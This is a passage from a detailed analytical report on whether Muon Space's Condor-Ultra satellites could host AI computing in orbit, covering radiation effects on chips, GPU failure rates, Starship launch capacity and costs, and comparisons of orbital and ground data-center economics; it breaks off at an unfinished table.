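Above the atmosphere, fast-moving particles from the Sun and deep space constantly pass through the satellite. Earth's magnetic field traps more of them in the Van Allen belts, two zones around the planet. These particles harm electronics in three ways.

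The mildest radiation effect is a bit flip. A memory cell stores a 0 or a 1 as a small electric charge, and a passing particle can leave enough charge behind to change one into the other. The cell still works afterwards, but the data is wrong. A more dangerous effect is latch-up, in which the particle opens a path for current where none should flow. The current can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power quickly. Over the years, charge also builds up in a chip's insulating layers, until transistors leak current or stop switching properly.

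Google tested the gradual effect by putting Trillium, one of its AI chips (TPUs), in a proton beam, which can deliver years of radiation in a short time. Forethought reports that the chip did not fail permanently at doses up to 15 kilorads, about 20 times what it would receive behind shielding over five years at 550 kilometers.

The memory was less robust. Google found irregularities in it starting at 2 kilorads, less than three times the expected five-year dose of 0.75 kilorads. At the same rate, the dose over the eight years Muon promises for Condor-Ultra would be 1.2 kilorads. That still leaves a margin, but much smaller than the figure of 20 suggests. Muon also offers orbits up to 1,100 kilometers, where the inner Van Allen belt adds much more radiation.

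Benoist argues that modern AI chips are more vulnerable than older ones because their transistors are so small. This is a fair concern about bit flips, since a smaller cell holds less charge and is easier to upset. But smaller transistors are in some ways less vulnerable to gradual wear, because their thinner insulating layers trap less charge. That may help explain why Trillium did so well. However, the test covered one design from one company, and protons don't reproduce all the effects of radiation in orbit. Heavier particles are rarer but deposit much more charge, so they are more likely to cause latch-up.

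Nvidia says Kyber Galaxy will tolerate radiation and recover from bit flips. GeekRadar points out that a customer needs to know how often the computer will have to stop and recover, and Nvidia has given no figure for that.

### Correcting flipped bits

Computers on the ground have bit flips too, and their memory can correct most of them. The most common method stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular set of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, so the memory can flip it back. If two bits flip, the memory can detect the error but can't correct it.

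Ordinary error correction takes 12.5% more storage. Stronger codes can survive the loss of a whole memory chip, but they take tens of percent more. With ordinary error correction, Forethought estimates that each GPU in orbit would have between 0.01 and 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year. At that rate, a Condor-Ultra with ten GPUs would on average have one every one to ten years, which is negligible for a machine answering questions. Inference never changes the weights, so the operator can also regularly reload the model from a clean copy.

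Training is more sensitive, because an error in one step can carry over into the next. A group of 1,000 GPUs would have an uncorrectable error every four days to five weeks. Saving the model regularly would limit the damage, as it does on the ground, so bit flips are a much smaller obstacle to training than slow links. But Forethought's estimate is based on limited data and applies to altitudes of 500 to 600 kilometers.

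### Chips that nobody can replace

Ordinary breakdowns could be a bigger problem than radiation. In Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs, hardware failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians could replace the broken parts. No one can replace a GPU that fails in orbit, and the solar panels and radiators that served it may go unused.

The failure rate of 9% a year that Forethought uses comes from Meta's experience. Counting all 419 failures would give 17%, so the 9% apparently covers only the GPUs, not cables, switches and other parts.

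To account for failed chips, Forethought adds 38%, which it rounds to about 40%, to the cost of everything except the chips. It excludes the chips because an operator on the ground would also have to buy replacements. The ground operator could install them in the same building, while an operator in orbit has to launch new panels, radiators and structure with them.

The 38% is the share of computing power lost by the end of the fifth year, so it is a rough guide to how much extra hardware to buy, but the right amount depends on what the customer wants. To average ten working GPUs over five years, the operator would need to start with between 12 and 13, or 25% extra. To have ten still working on the last day, it would need to start with 16, or 60% extra.

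Forethought is also unsure whether 9% is too high or too low. It could be too low because it is a rate for chips on the ground, which doesn't include latch-up or other radiation damage. It could be too high because a satellite has no dust or humidity, and one in a dawn-dusk orbit stays at a fairly steady temperature. New hardware also tends to fail more in its first months, and a careful operator would find the weakest chips in testing before launch.

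Muon's customers could reduce the waste by carrying spare chips that stay switched off. Ten working GPUs would lose about one a year, so a satellite would need roughly five spares for five years, or seven to eight for eight years. At 7 kilograms each, eight spares would add 56 kilograms. The panels and radiators could stay the same size and would always support ten working chips. But GPUs are expensive, and the last spare would be eight years out of date when it came into use.

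### What has run in orbit so far

Companies have already run AI models on satellites, mostly small models on small chips. Starcloud-1, which weighs 60 kilograms, is the closest to a small data center because it carries an H100. Starcloud reported in December 2025 that it had used the satellite to run Gemma, an open model from Google, and to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. According to Forethought, the operators of China's Three-Body Computing Constellation have 12 satellites in orbit and have run a version of Qwen3 on them.

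Other companies use Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module for robots and other machines, which uses only tens of watts. Kepler Communications has 40 of them on ten laser-linked satellites and uses them to manage data traffic and process data for customers. Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth, has put them on its Pelican satellites. The European Space Agency's Φsat-2 uses an onboard chip to find pictures obscured by clouds.

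These missions show that AI models can run in orbit, but they provide little evidence about how long large GPUs last there. At Forethought's failure rate, a single H100 has a 91% chance of surviving its first year, and survival would be likely whether the true annual rate is 2% or 15%. An operator would need dozens of GPUs in orbit for several years to measure the rate accurately. None of these satellites has had to remove nearly as much heat as ten Rubin GPUs would produce.

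Starmind should provide the first real test of how 72 GPUs hold up in orbit. Nvidia (2026) confirmed in August that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted NVL72. If SpaceX launches it in 2027 and publishes the results, Muon could learn from them before its first Condor-Ultra flies.

### Which work is worth sending up?

A computing satellite is best suited to jobs that need a lot of calculation for each bit sent over its link. Answering questions is a good example, because a few bytes of text require billions of calculations. Writing software and searching for mathematical proofs are similar. Jobs that start with a large amount of data on the ground are a poor fit. Uploading a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of company records would take nearly four days even if it used the whole Starlink link, and a ground data center may already have the data nearby.

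Muon's present design would suit work that can wait better than a chatbot. The satellite can run at full power for only about a quarter of each orbit, so it could process stored requests in bursts. A chatbot's users expect answers at any time, so the operator would need several satellites taking turns.

Buck wants Kyber Galaxy to run inference for customers on Earth and to process satellite data in orbit. TechSpot calls the second use more concrete. Casterline (2026) writes in *NVIDIA GeoNeMo Helps Developers Build Agents to Speed Geospatial Intelligence* that turning satellite observations into something useful can take hours or days. Planet expects onboard Nvidia chips to cut its image processing time from several hours to seconds.

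Laser links make a computing satellite practical, but they also weaken the case for sorting images in orbit, because a camera satellite with its own link wouldn't have to wait to pass over a ground station. With a Starlink terminal, it could send down a terabyte of images in just over five minutes from almost anywhere in its orbit, and a data center on the ground could sort them. Sending the images to a separate computing satellite would require a similar link and save only a fraction of a second.

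Onboard computing still makes sense for a radar that collects more data than its link can carry, or for a military customer that doesn't want to depend on SpaceX's network. In both cases, the chips would be on the satellite that carries the sensor, and Condor-Ultra has the surface and the peak power for that. GeekRadar suggests judging the first flights by how soon after taking a picture they can get a useful answer to someone on the ground. By that measure, a camera satellite with a few small chips and a good laser link might do as well as one with ten Rubin GPUs.

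## What does the plan need from Starship?

Muon could launch the first Condor-Ultra on a Falcon 9. It needs Starship for the hundreds or thousands of satellites that are supposed to follow, because no other rocket could carry dozens at a time or is expected to launch them as cheaply. By early December 2026, Starship had reached orbit twice and had deployed only SpaceX's own satellites there.

### Flat satellites in a stack

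Muon uses "Starship-class", which isn't an official category, for a satellite shaped to suit that rocket. Reim describes Condor-Ultra as "flat-packing" and "sized to fill" the payload bay. Most large satellites are boxes that sit on their own mounts with a lot of empty space around them. Flat satellites fold their solar panels against their bodies, so the launch crew can stack many of them on top of one another. SpaceX has launched thousands of Starlink satellites this way on the Falcon 9.

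The Falcon 9 drops its nose cone on the way up and releases satellites from the open end. Starship has to return with its nose attached, so it pushes flat satellites out through a narrow slot in its side. After each one leaves, a mechanism moves the next into position, much like a Pez dispenser. Smirin told Payload that Condor-Ultra would be able to use this mechanism.

The slot limits what a customer can attach, since antennas, radiators and solar panels have to fold flat enough to pass through it. For outside customers, SpaceX's *Starship Users Guide* (2020) instead describes a door in the nose that opens like a clamshell so the payload can tilt out. That would suit a bulky antenna better, but SpaceX has not yet used such a door in orbit.

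According to the guide, the bay has a usable diameter of 8 meters inside a rocket 9 meters wide. The current web page, SpaceX's *Starship*, still lists the outer diameter as 9 meters, so the bay is probably about the same size today. Condor-Ultra's body measures about 3 by 7 meters:

diagonal = √(3² + 7²) = 7.6 meters

The full-size body would fit flat in Starship's payload bay with about 19 centimeters to spare at each corner, which suggests that Muon sized it for this bay. The real margin is smaller, because the dispenser needs some of that space and the satellites must stay inside the 8-meter circle even when they sway during launch. Two stacks would not fit side by side, since they would need a circle 9.2 meters across. The body would not lie flat in any other rocket now flying. Blue Origin's New Glenn, the next widest, is 7 meters across on the outside.

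### How many fit in one launch?

SpaceX designed Starship to carry more than 100 metric tons to orbit while recovering both stages. A 100-ton load could include at most 54 Condor-Ultras at their loaded weight of about 1,850 kilograms each, or 66 without payloads. For a 100-kilowatt version weighing between 3.6 and 7.5 tons, the maximum would be between 13 and 27.

The stack may run out of height before the rocket runs out of lifting power. SpaceX's guide offers up to 22 meters of height for tall payloads, but a body 7 meters long stops fitting almost as soon as the nose begins to narrow. The stack therefore has to stay in the straight part of the bay. Muon hasn't published the satellite's folded thickness, and the space available with the dispenser installed is also unknown, so the table tries several values:

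| Thickness of one folded satellite | Number in a 10 m stack | Number in a 15 m stack |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 66 | 100 |
| 20 cm | 50 | 75 |
| 30 cm | 33 | 50 |
| 40 cm | 25 | 37 |

A satellite full of AI chips would be thicker than the version Muon has specified. Its 113 square meters of solar panels would fold into about six layers over a 21-square-meter body, and its radiators would add one to three more. If each layer took up 2 centimeters and the body 20, the satellite would be 34 to 38 centimeters thick. A 10-meter stack would hold 26 to 29 satellites and a 15-meter stack would hold 39 to 44, so height would be the limit in both cases. The version with an average of 5 kilowatts needs only two layers of panels, which would make it 24 centimeters thick. The shorter stack would hold 41 of these and the taller one 62, so either height or weight could be the limit.

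SpaceX has so far put 26 Starlink V3 satellites into orbit on each of two Starship flights, and this is the best practical guide for planning. A commonly quoted weight for the V3 is about two tons, which would make each load roughly 52 tons, half of what SpaceX advertises. SpaceX may have been limited by height or simply cautious with a new rocket. A Muon customer could reasonably plan on about 26 satellites per launch and treat 54 as the most to hope for.

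Ex Terra JSC's *Starship-Optimized Spacecraft Platform Targets Constellation Scale* reports in its subheading that hundreds of Condor-Ultras could fit in a single launch. This is almost certainly a misreading of the June release, in which Muon Space refers to constellations of hundreds to thousands of satellites. Two hundred loaded satellites would weigh 370 tons.

Smaller rockets would carry far fewer. Dyer uses a payload of about 15 tons for the Falcon 9, and Rocket Lab lists 13 tons for Neutron:

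| Rocket | Payload to low orbit | Condor-Ultras, by weight | Position of the full-size body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 100 tons (advertised) | 54 | Lying flat |
| Falcon 9 | 15 tons | 8 | Standing on end |
| Neutron | 13 tons | 7 | Standing on end |

The Falcon 9's nose cone is 5.2 meters wide outside, with about 4.6 meters usable, according to SpaceX's *Falcon User's Guide* (2015), so a 7-meter body would have to stand upright. A row of satellites 3 meters wide could be √(4.6² − 3²) ≈ 3.5 meters deep, which leaves room for eight if each is no more than 43 centimeters thick. Weight is therefore more likely than space to limit how many a Falcon 9 can carry. Muon could also offer a shorter body, since the design is modular. Both rockets would carry less to the dawn-dusk orbit than the table shows.

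### Getting to the right orbit

On its first orbital flight, Starship released the satellites at a height of about 290 kilometers. Condor-Ultra is meant to work between 475 and 1,100 kilometers, so it might have to climb there with its own thruster. A satellite that spirals slowly outward needs a speed change equal to the difference between its orbital speeds at the two heights, which is about 0.15 kilometers per second to reach 550 kilometers and 0.43 to reach 1,100.

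Muon lists a total velocity change of 0.6 kilometers per second over the satellite's life. Climbing from 290 to 550 kilometers would use a quarter of that, which is acceptable. Climbing to 1,100 kilometers would leave only 0.17 kilometers per second, and bringing the satellite down at the end of its life would take at least 0.2. Starship would therefore have to release the satellites higher for them to operate at the top of Muon's range. SpaceX's guide gives the 100-ton capacity for orbits up to 500 kilometers, including the steeply tilted orbits a data center would want, but SpaceX has not yet flown anything close to that.

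Many Starlink launches would also be unsuitable for Condor-Ultra, because many Starlink satellites fly in orbits tilted about 53 degrees from the equator, while a dawn-dusk orbit is tilted 97 to 99. Changing the tilt that much would require a velocity change of nearly 6 kilometers per second, ten times what the thruster can provide. A data center customer would need to share a flight with other satellites bound for the dawn-dusk orbit or fill a Starship alone. A full load of 54 satellites would supply about a megawatt of peak payload power, so matching a 100-megawatt data center would take 93 launches, or 193 if each carried 26 satellites.

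### Where Starship stands

SpaceX has flown Starship 15 times, including four flights in 2026. The dates and results come from *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) for Flight 12, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (Boyle, 2026) for Flight 13, *Starship returns to Earth* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) for Flight 14, and *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage After Booster Explodes in Gulf* (EconoTimes, 2026) for Flight 15.

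| Flight | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | First flight of the current model, Version 3; did not aim for orbit |
| 13 | 24 July | Released the first working Starlink V3 satellites, on a flight short of orbit |
| 14 | 28 September | Reached orbit for the first time and released 26 satellites |
| 15 | 13 November | Put 26 more satellites into orbit; the launch tower caught the upper stage the next day |

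Starship consists of a booster, Super Heavy, and an upper stage that SpaceX calls Ship. SpaceX wants to catch both in the mechanical arms of a launch tower and fly them again. On Flight 15, it caught a Ship for the first time, 22.5 hours after launch. The booster did its part in getting the satellites to orbit, but it had a low-fuel alarm on its way back, so it diverted to the Gulf of Mexico and was lost (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*).

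Smith (2026), in *Starship IFT-15 is in Orbit*, counts three earlier booster catches, on Flights 5, 7 and 8. Spaceflight Now reports four, but Smith's count is more convincing because it names the flights. SpaceX has twice flown a used booster but never a used Ship, because it had not recovered a Ship intact before November. Wall notes that SpaceX still has to show that either stage can fly again quickly.

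Starship's flight rate is rising. The gaps between this year's flights were 63, 66 and 46 days. *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours* (Lausson, 2026) reports that SpaceX wants to launch Flight 16 as early as 16 December, which would make the next gap 33 days, the shortest so far. At that pace, Starship would fly 11 times a year. Musk's target of 10,000 flights a year by 2030 is about 900 times that.

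SpaceX has two launch pads in Texas and is building three more in Florida. In 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, approved up to 25 Starship flights a year from the Texas site. In November 2026, it scheduled public meetings about allowing more.

SpaceX has invited outside customers to book Starship since at least 2020, and its guide to the rocket describes both whole and shared flights. NASA has hired SpaceX to land astronauts on the Moon with a version of Starship, and the companies behind Starlab, a planned space station, chose the rocket in 2024. But no outside customer's satellite has reached orbit on Starship yet, and Muon hasn't announced a booking.

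Starship will probably be carrying satellites regularly by 2028, when Muon wants to deliver the first Condor-Ultra, but it is much less certain to have spare room for outside customers at a low price. NASA's Moon landing is planned for the same year and will take several extra Starship flights to refuel the lander in space. SpaceX also has its own Starlink satellites to launch.

### Dyer's model of launch costs

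A rocket's cost per flight depends heavily on how often it flies. Dyer published a calculator for this in *When Kepler Meets Turing*, the essay that prompted the conversation in Space Capital (2026). It works out what a flight costs the rocket's operator, which is less than a customer would pay:

cost per kilogram = (fixed costs + hardware + propellant + launch operations) ÷ payload

The fixed costs are the launch pads, factories and staff that the company pays for whether it launches or not. Dyer divides these costs by the number of flights in a year.

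Hardware gets cheaper as the company builds more of it. Dyer assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost of one vehicle by 15%, starting from a rate of ten a year:

cost of one vehicle = starting cost × (number built per year ÷ 10)^(−0.234)

A 15% reduction per doubling gives an exponent of −0.234, because 2^(−0.234) is 0.85. If a vehicle flies several times, each flight accounts for only a share of its cost.

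Dyer's default inputs describe something like a Falcon 9, which throws away its upper stage and reuses its booster. A complete rocket costs $60 million at the starting rate, half of it for each stage. The booster flies ten times, fixed costs are $600 million a year and the payload is 15 tons. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, which gives:

| Item | Calculation | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
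| Fixed costs | $600 million ÷ 165 | $3.6 million |
| New upper stage | $30 million × 16.5^(−0.234) | $15.5 million |
| Share of a booster | $30 million × 1.65^(−0.234) ÷ 10 | $2.7 million |
| Propellant | 475 tons at $0.90 per kilogram | $0.4 million |
| Total | | $22.3 million |

That is about $1,500 per kilogram before launch operations, for which Dyer gives no default figure. The discarded upper stage accounts for 70% of the total, which is why the catch on 14 November matters so much for launch costs. Reusing boosters has already removed most of the booster's cost from a Falcon 9 flight, and the largest remaining saving is from reusing the upper stage.

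Dyer's formula for a partly reusable rocket mistakenly applies the booster's share of the hardware cost to the discarded upper stage, and the upper stage's share to the reused booster. With the default split of 50%, the error doesn't change the result. If the booster made up 70% of the cost, the formula as printed would give about $1,830 per kilogram, and the corrected version $1,140.

A second simplification, in every version of the model, is that Dyer bases the learning curve on the number of vehicles a company builds in a year, rather than on the usual total of all the vehicles it has ever built. In the model, a company that reuses its rockets more builds fewer of them and so pays more for each. A real company would keep at least some of what it had learned, though it would still have to spread its costs over fewer vehicles.

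### The same sums for Starship

SpaceX hasn't published the Starship figures the model needs, so the next table assumes $100 million for a complete vehicle at the starting rate, $1 billion a year in fixed costs and a payload of 100 tons. Propellant costs $1.6 million per flight at Dyer's prices. The first row treats every vehicle as new, which is close to how SpaceX operates Starship today.

| Flights per year | Flights per vehicle | Fixed costs per flight | Hardware per flight | Cost per kilogram |
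|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | $91 million | $98 million | $1,900 |
| 25 | 5 | $40 million | $24 million | $650 |
| 60 | 10 | $17 million | $11 million | $295 |
| 200 | 10 | $5 million | $8.5 million | $150 |
| 1,000 | 50 | $1 million | $1.7 million | $43 |

At today's flight rate, Starship would cost more per kilogram than a Falcon 9, even carrying a full 100 tons. With the roughly 50 tons it seems to have carried so far, it would cost about $3,800 per kilogram. For the cost to fall, Starship has to be both reused and flown often.

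Dyer thinks orbital data centers need a five- to tenfold cut in launch costs, which means $150 to $300 per kilogram in the model. On these assumptions, Starship would reach that range with 60 to 200 flights a year. Dyer is more pessimistic and argues that SpaceX would have to launch ten times as often as it does now, or around 1,650 times a year. His estimate may be higher because the calculator's default payload is 15 tons. A fully reusable rocket of that size would cost about $610 per kilogram at 165 flights a year and $250 at 1,650. With a 100-ton payload and the same default inputs otherwise, the cost would be $105 per kilogram at only 165 flights a year.

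All of these figures are probably too low. The model leaves out the cost of inspecting and repairing a vehicle between flights, which would add $50 per kilogram if it came to $5 million per flight. It also leaves out failed launches and the billions SpaceX has spent on development. The last row is the least realistic, because a company couldn't launch 1,000 times a year from the same few pads. If the company's fixed costs rose to $5 billion, the cost per kilogram would nearly double to $83.

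In *From Sputnik to starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) find an exceptionally fast learning rate across more than 4,400 past launches and project a cost of around $300 per kilogram by 2040. That cost is at the upper end of the range Dyer needs, and 2040 is 12 years after the first Condor-Ultra is due. A long-term trend could miss a sudden change, such as the first rocket to reuse both stages. Still, the projection suggests that Muon's customers shouldn't count on launches at $300 per kilogram in the early 2030s.

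### Cheap launches need customers, and customers need cheap launches

Starship will become cheap only if it flies often, which requires enough payloads, but many potential customers, including orbital data centers, are waiting for the price to fall. In a 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Muon Space CEO on data center satellites* (2025), Dyer compared Starship to a Boeing 737. Nobody could afford a ticket if an airline flew the plane only five times a year, but flying it ten times a day spreads its cost over enough flights to make tickets affordable.

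SpaceX solved this problem for the Falcon 9 by launching thousands of its own Starlink satellites, which paid for a high flight rate and lowered the cost of everyone else's launches. Dyer thinks Starship needs a similar source of demand to reach three to five launches a day, and that AI computing in orbit could provide it.

Starlink may not need enough launches this time to sustain the flight rate the model calls for. Each new V3 satellite has ten times the capacity of the previous generation, according to Spaceflight Now. The present network has about 11,000 satellites, so 1,100 V3s could match its capacity. Starship could launch those in 42 flights, which is less than a year's worth at the model's rate.

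SpaceX, though, wants 100,000 V3 satellites, which would take about 3,850 flights at 26 satellites each. Replacing them every five years would take 770 flights a year, well above the 60 to 200 in the model. The million satellites it wants for Starmind would require thousands more. SpaceX could therefore start the cycle without any outside customer if enough people pay for a Starlink network many times the size of today's.

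Muon can do little to bring launch costs down itself. Even if its factory built 500 Condor-Ultras a year, they would fill only ten Starships by weight, or 20 if each carried 26 satellites. Starship needs to fly hundreds of times a year, so those flights would make little difference. Muon is relying on SpaceX to lower launch costs, and SpaceX would do so largely by launching satellites that compete with Muon's. Forethought raises the same concern about the whole field, because cheap computing in orbit probably depends on one launch company that also develops its own AI models.

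### What if Starship is late?

A Starship delay needn't hold up the first satellite. Smirin told SpaceNews that versions for the Falcon 9 and Neutron "are available now" and that stacking in Starship would come after the rocket enters service. But if the first Condor-Ultra flew upright on a Falcon 9, Muon would learn little about how the Starship version would handle launch. The rocket's thrust acts along the length of an upright satellite, but through the thickness of one lying flat in a stack, which also has to support the satellites above it. Muon would have to design and test for both, and it would still have to prove that the satellite can leave through Starship's slot without jamming.

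A large fleet would depend much more on Starship. Without it, launching 500 Condor-Ultras would take at least 72 Neutrons or 63 Falcon 9s, equal to more than a third of the Falcon 9 launches in 2025. At the $1,500 per kilogram in Dyer's model, a Falcon 9 launch would cost about $2.8 million per satellite, compared with roughly $280,000 to $560,000 on Starship at $150 to $300 per kilogram. For 500 satellites, the difference is between $1.1 billion and $1.2 billion, several times what Muon has raised from investors. The difference in what customers pay could be larger or smaller, since SpaceX doesn't have to pass on its savings.

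Muon's customers would pay most of that cost, and some could afford it. SpaceX built Starlink with the Falcon 9, so a communications company might find Condor-Ultra worth buying without Starship, particularly if the company serves people or devices that ground networks can't reach. A company that sells AI computing would have much more trouble absorbing the extra cost because it has to compete with data centers on the ground.

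The 100-kilowatt version depends most on Starship. Each satellite would weigh 3.6 to 7.5 tons, so a Falcon 9 could lift only two to four. The folded solar panels would be about five times as thick as those of a 20-kilowatt data center satellite. Their 27 layers, at 2 centimeters each, would add more than half a meter to the satellite's thickness. Even Starship's slot might be too narrow unless Muon made the body larger or used thinner panels.

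## Would it be cheaper than a data center on the ground?

Condor-Ultra would not be cheaper at today's launch prices. Muon's chief executive, Jonny Dyer, told Space Capital's audience that a large orbital data center costs roughly eight to ten times as much as its equivalent on the ground. Independent estimates range from 1.5 to 8 times. Most forecasters think orbital data centers could match or nearly match the cost of those on the ground between the early 2030s and 2040 if launches become very cheap. Even then, Condor-Ultra as specified would cost too much unless Muon could also build it for a fraction of what satellites cost today.

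### Why Dyer still expects it

To close the gap, Dyer said, launches have to become about five times cheaper and about ten times more frequent. The Falcon 9 flies 100 to 200 times a year, and Dyer wants 500 to 1,000 flights, which is closer to five times as many. The satellites have to become cheaper too, because even if launch were the entire cost of an orbital data center, dividing it by five would leave orbit 1.6 to 2 times as expensive as the ground.

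Elon Musk has predicted that orbit will be the cheapest place for AI within about three years. In the essay that prompted the Space Capital talk, Dyer called this "not realistic", because Starship was still in development and no factory could build a million satellites. He was less dismissive on stage, where he said "It may very well be that Elon's right" and added that the exact date hardly matters because the industry is heading that way regardless.

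Dyer gives several reasons for that confidence. Rocket companies need cargo for their new reusable rockets, satellite makers want a bigger market, hyperscalers can't get power fast enough, and the American government wants a strong commercial space industry. The engineering is also getting easier, since companies have learned to fly ordinary commercial electronics in low orbit. Dyer also expects more of the world's data to start in orbit or pass through it, so processing some of that data there would be natural.

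These are good reasons to expect investment, but investment doesn't guarantee low costs. Dyer conceded this in the essay, warning that many investors own stakes in both AI and space companies, so they profit from both the power shortage and the proposed solution. He also wrote that he could be wrong if AI models come to need far less computing or if companies find enough power on the ground.

### Why the estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times

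Bain & Company, a consultancy, estimates that 100 megawatts of orbital data centers would cost about 50% more per kilowatt than data centers on the ground. Dyer's figure is at least five times higher. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Bain includes the chips, which cost about the same in orbit and on the ground.

In the SemiAnalysis model, Nishball and colleagues estimate the 2026 cost of a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips drawing 30.5 kilowatts. Without the chips and servers, the cluster costs $3.1 million in orbit, 8.1 times the $382,000 it costs on the ground. The chips and servers add nearly $1 million in each case, bringing the totals to $4.1 million and $1.4 million and reducing the ratio to 2.9. Dyer didn't specify whether his figure includes chips, but it fits the comparison without them.

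Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) estimates that, before chips, a watt of capacity costs about $75 in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of 4.4. It adds that Nvidia's next large systems may cost $100 per watt. If that figure covers a complete data center on the ground, chips and servers account for $83 of it. The same equipment in orbit would bring the total there to $158, or 1.6 times as much, which is close to Bain's ratio. Expensive chips therefore lower the ratio, but orbit still costs $58 more per watt.

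Most of the remaining difference comes from the assumed launch cost. Bain uses $600 per kilogram for the Falcon 9, while Nishball and colleagues use $1,400 to $1,800. Turyshev uses SpaceX's list price of $74 million for up to 22 tons, or $3,360 per kilogram. Bain's figure can only be what a flight costs SpaceX, and even then it is less than half the estimate from Dyer's calculator for that same cost. Using $600 in the SemiAnalysis example lowers the ratio with chips from about 3 to 2.25. To reach 1.5, Bain must also assume cheaper or lighter satellites, or higher running costs on the ground.

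Some of Bain's numbers are hard to reconcile. Bain estimates that a gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches at 23 tons each, or 23 kilograms per kilowatt. At $600 per kilogram, launch would cost $13,800 per kilowatt. But Bain also says that launching a 100-megawatt system costs more than its computing hardware, which Forethought puts at $25,600 per kilowatt. The 50% is best treated as the optimistic end of the range.

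Two more estimates fall in between. Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries estimates that a gigawatt for five years costs $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground, according to TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality*. His ground figure is lower than Forethought's figure for chips alone, so he evidently left chips out. BCG, another consultancy, includes chips and estimates that a data center in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground over 20 years.

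| Estimate for today | Chips included? | Cost of orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Space Capital (Dyer) | Probably not | 8–10 times |
| Nishball and colleagues | No | 8.1 times |
| Futurum Group | No | 4.4 times |
| TechTarget (McCalip) | Probably not | 3.2 times |
| Nishball and colleagues | Yes | 2.9 times |
| BCG | Yes | 2.5–3 times |
| Bain & Company | Yes | 1.5 times |

### How cheap would launches have to be?

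Published break-even prices run from $50 to $1,000 per kilogram, but they answer different questions.

Forethought compares the full cost of a gigawatt over five years. It holds the chips at $25.6 billion in every case and varies everything else:

| Case | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, solar panels with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
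| Ground, solar panels with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion |

A rough interpolation between the first two orbital cases suggests that an orbital data center would cost the same as one powered by solar and batteries on the ground at a launch price of about $185 per kilogram, and the same as the cheapest ground case at about $120. Forethought rounds the lower figure to $100 for overall parity. Its separate figure of $250 applies only to the power supply. At that launch price, a kilowatt of steady solar power would cost about the same in orbit as from an off-grid plant on the ground.

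Google's study makes a narrower comparison, between the cost of launching a satellite and the cost of electricity for a data center on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues take a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kilograms and has panels of about 28 kilowatts, and spread its launch cost over five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch costs $14,700 per kilowatt per year. At $200 per kilogram, a price they think SpaceX could reach by about 2035, it costs $810. A ground data center in the United States spends $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity, so the two costs would then be roughly equal. TechTarget presents the $14,700 as the cost of orbital power, but it covers only the launch, not the satellite. The researchers caution that their comparison is not a full economic analysis.

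The other models put less weight on a single launch price. Bain & Company thinks orbit could start to be cheaper than the ground by the mid-2030s, but that would take lighter satellites as well as launches at $50 to $100 per kilogram. Nishball and colleagues expect orbit to cost about 30% more in the early 2030s and the same around 2040. In their example, even at the $250 per kilogram that SpaceX hopes for, the satellite and its launch would still cost about $1.75 million, more than four times as much as the ground facility. Solar panels, radiators and construction would also have to get cheaper for orbit to match the ground.

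BCG doubts that orbital data centers will ever be quite as cheap as those on the ground. It finds that if launch costs fell by two thirds and satellites weighed half as much, a data center in orbit would still cost 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as one on the ground, depending on how many satellites fail. With Starship at its cheapest and few failures, it would cost 1.1 times as much.

Chips make up about half of BCG's orbital total, or $330 million to $375 million per megawatt over 20 years. That is more than the model's full cost for a ground data center, $230 million to $300 million. BCG must also be making the unusual assumption that an orbital operator buys far more chips than one on the ground, presumably because each failed satellite takes working chips with it. If real satellites proved more reliable than BCG assumes, its orbital estimate would be too high.

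Most of these thresholds are easier for SpaceX to meet than for Muon. Forethought's $100 per kilogram is the rocket operator's own cost, whereas Muon's customers would pay the price SpaceX charges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a Starship that flew ten times might cost SpaceX $60 per kilogram, but that customers could pay nearly $250, because SpaceX's profit margin may be as high as 75%. SpaceX's own satellites could therefore match the cost of a data center on the ground while its customers were still paying more than twice the break-even price for launch.

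### The calculation for Condor-Ultra

Turyshev's method is the easiest to apply to a particular satellite. It leaves out the chips and asks whether everything else in orbit costs less than the building, power supply and cooling it would replace:

(launch + construction, in dollars per kg) × kg per kW + data links + operations ≤ ground cost per kW

Turyshev assumes that a data center on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, depending on the region and the quality of the facility. To match that, a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch, before any spending on links or operations.

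Condor-Ultra has a mass of 75 kilograms per kilowatt, based on the mass of Muon's platform without payload and its peak power. To match the ground benchmark, building and launching it would have to cost no more than $133 to $533 per kilogram, or $200,000 to $800,000 for the whole 20-kilowatt satellite. At about $3,400 per kilogram, close to the Falcon 9's list price, launch alone would cost $255,000 per kilowatt, or $5.1 million for the satellite. That is 6 to 25 times the ground benchmark, not including the cost of building the satellite.

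A lighter satellite helps in direct proportion. The table applies the same formula to other versions, including the range for a 100-kilowatt satellite in Turyshev's model and the weight SpaceX claims for AI1:

| Satellite | kg per kW | Allowance for launch and construction, per kg | Launch at $3,400 per kg | Launch at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
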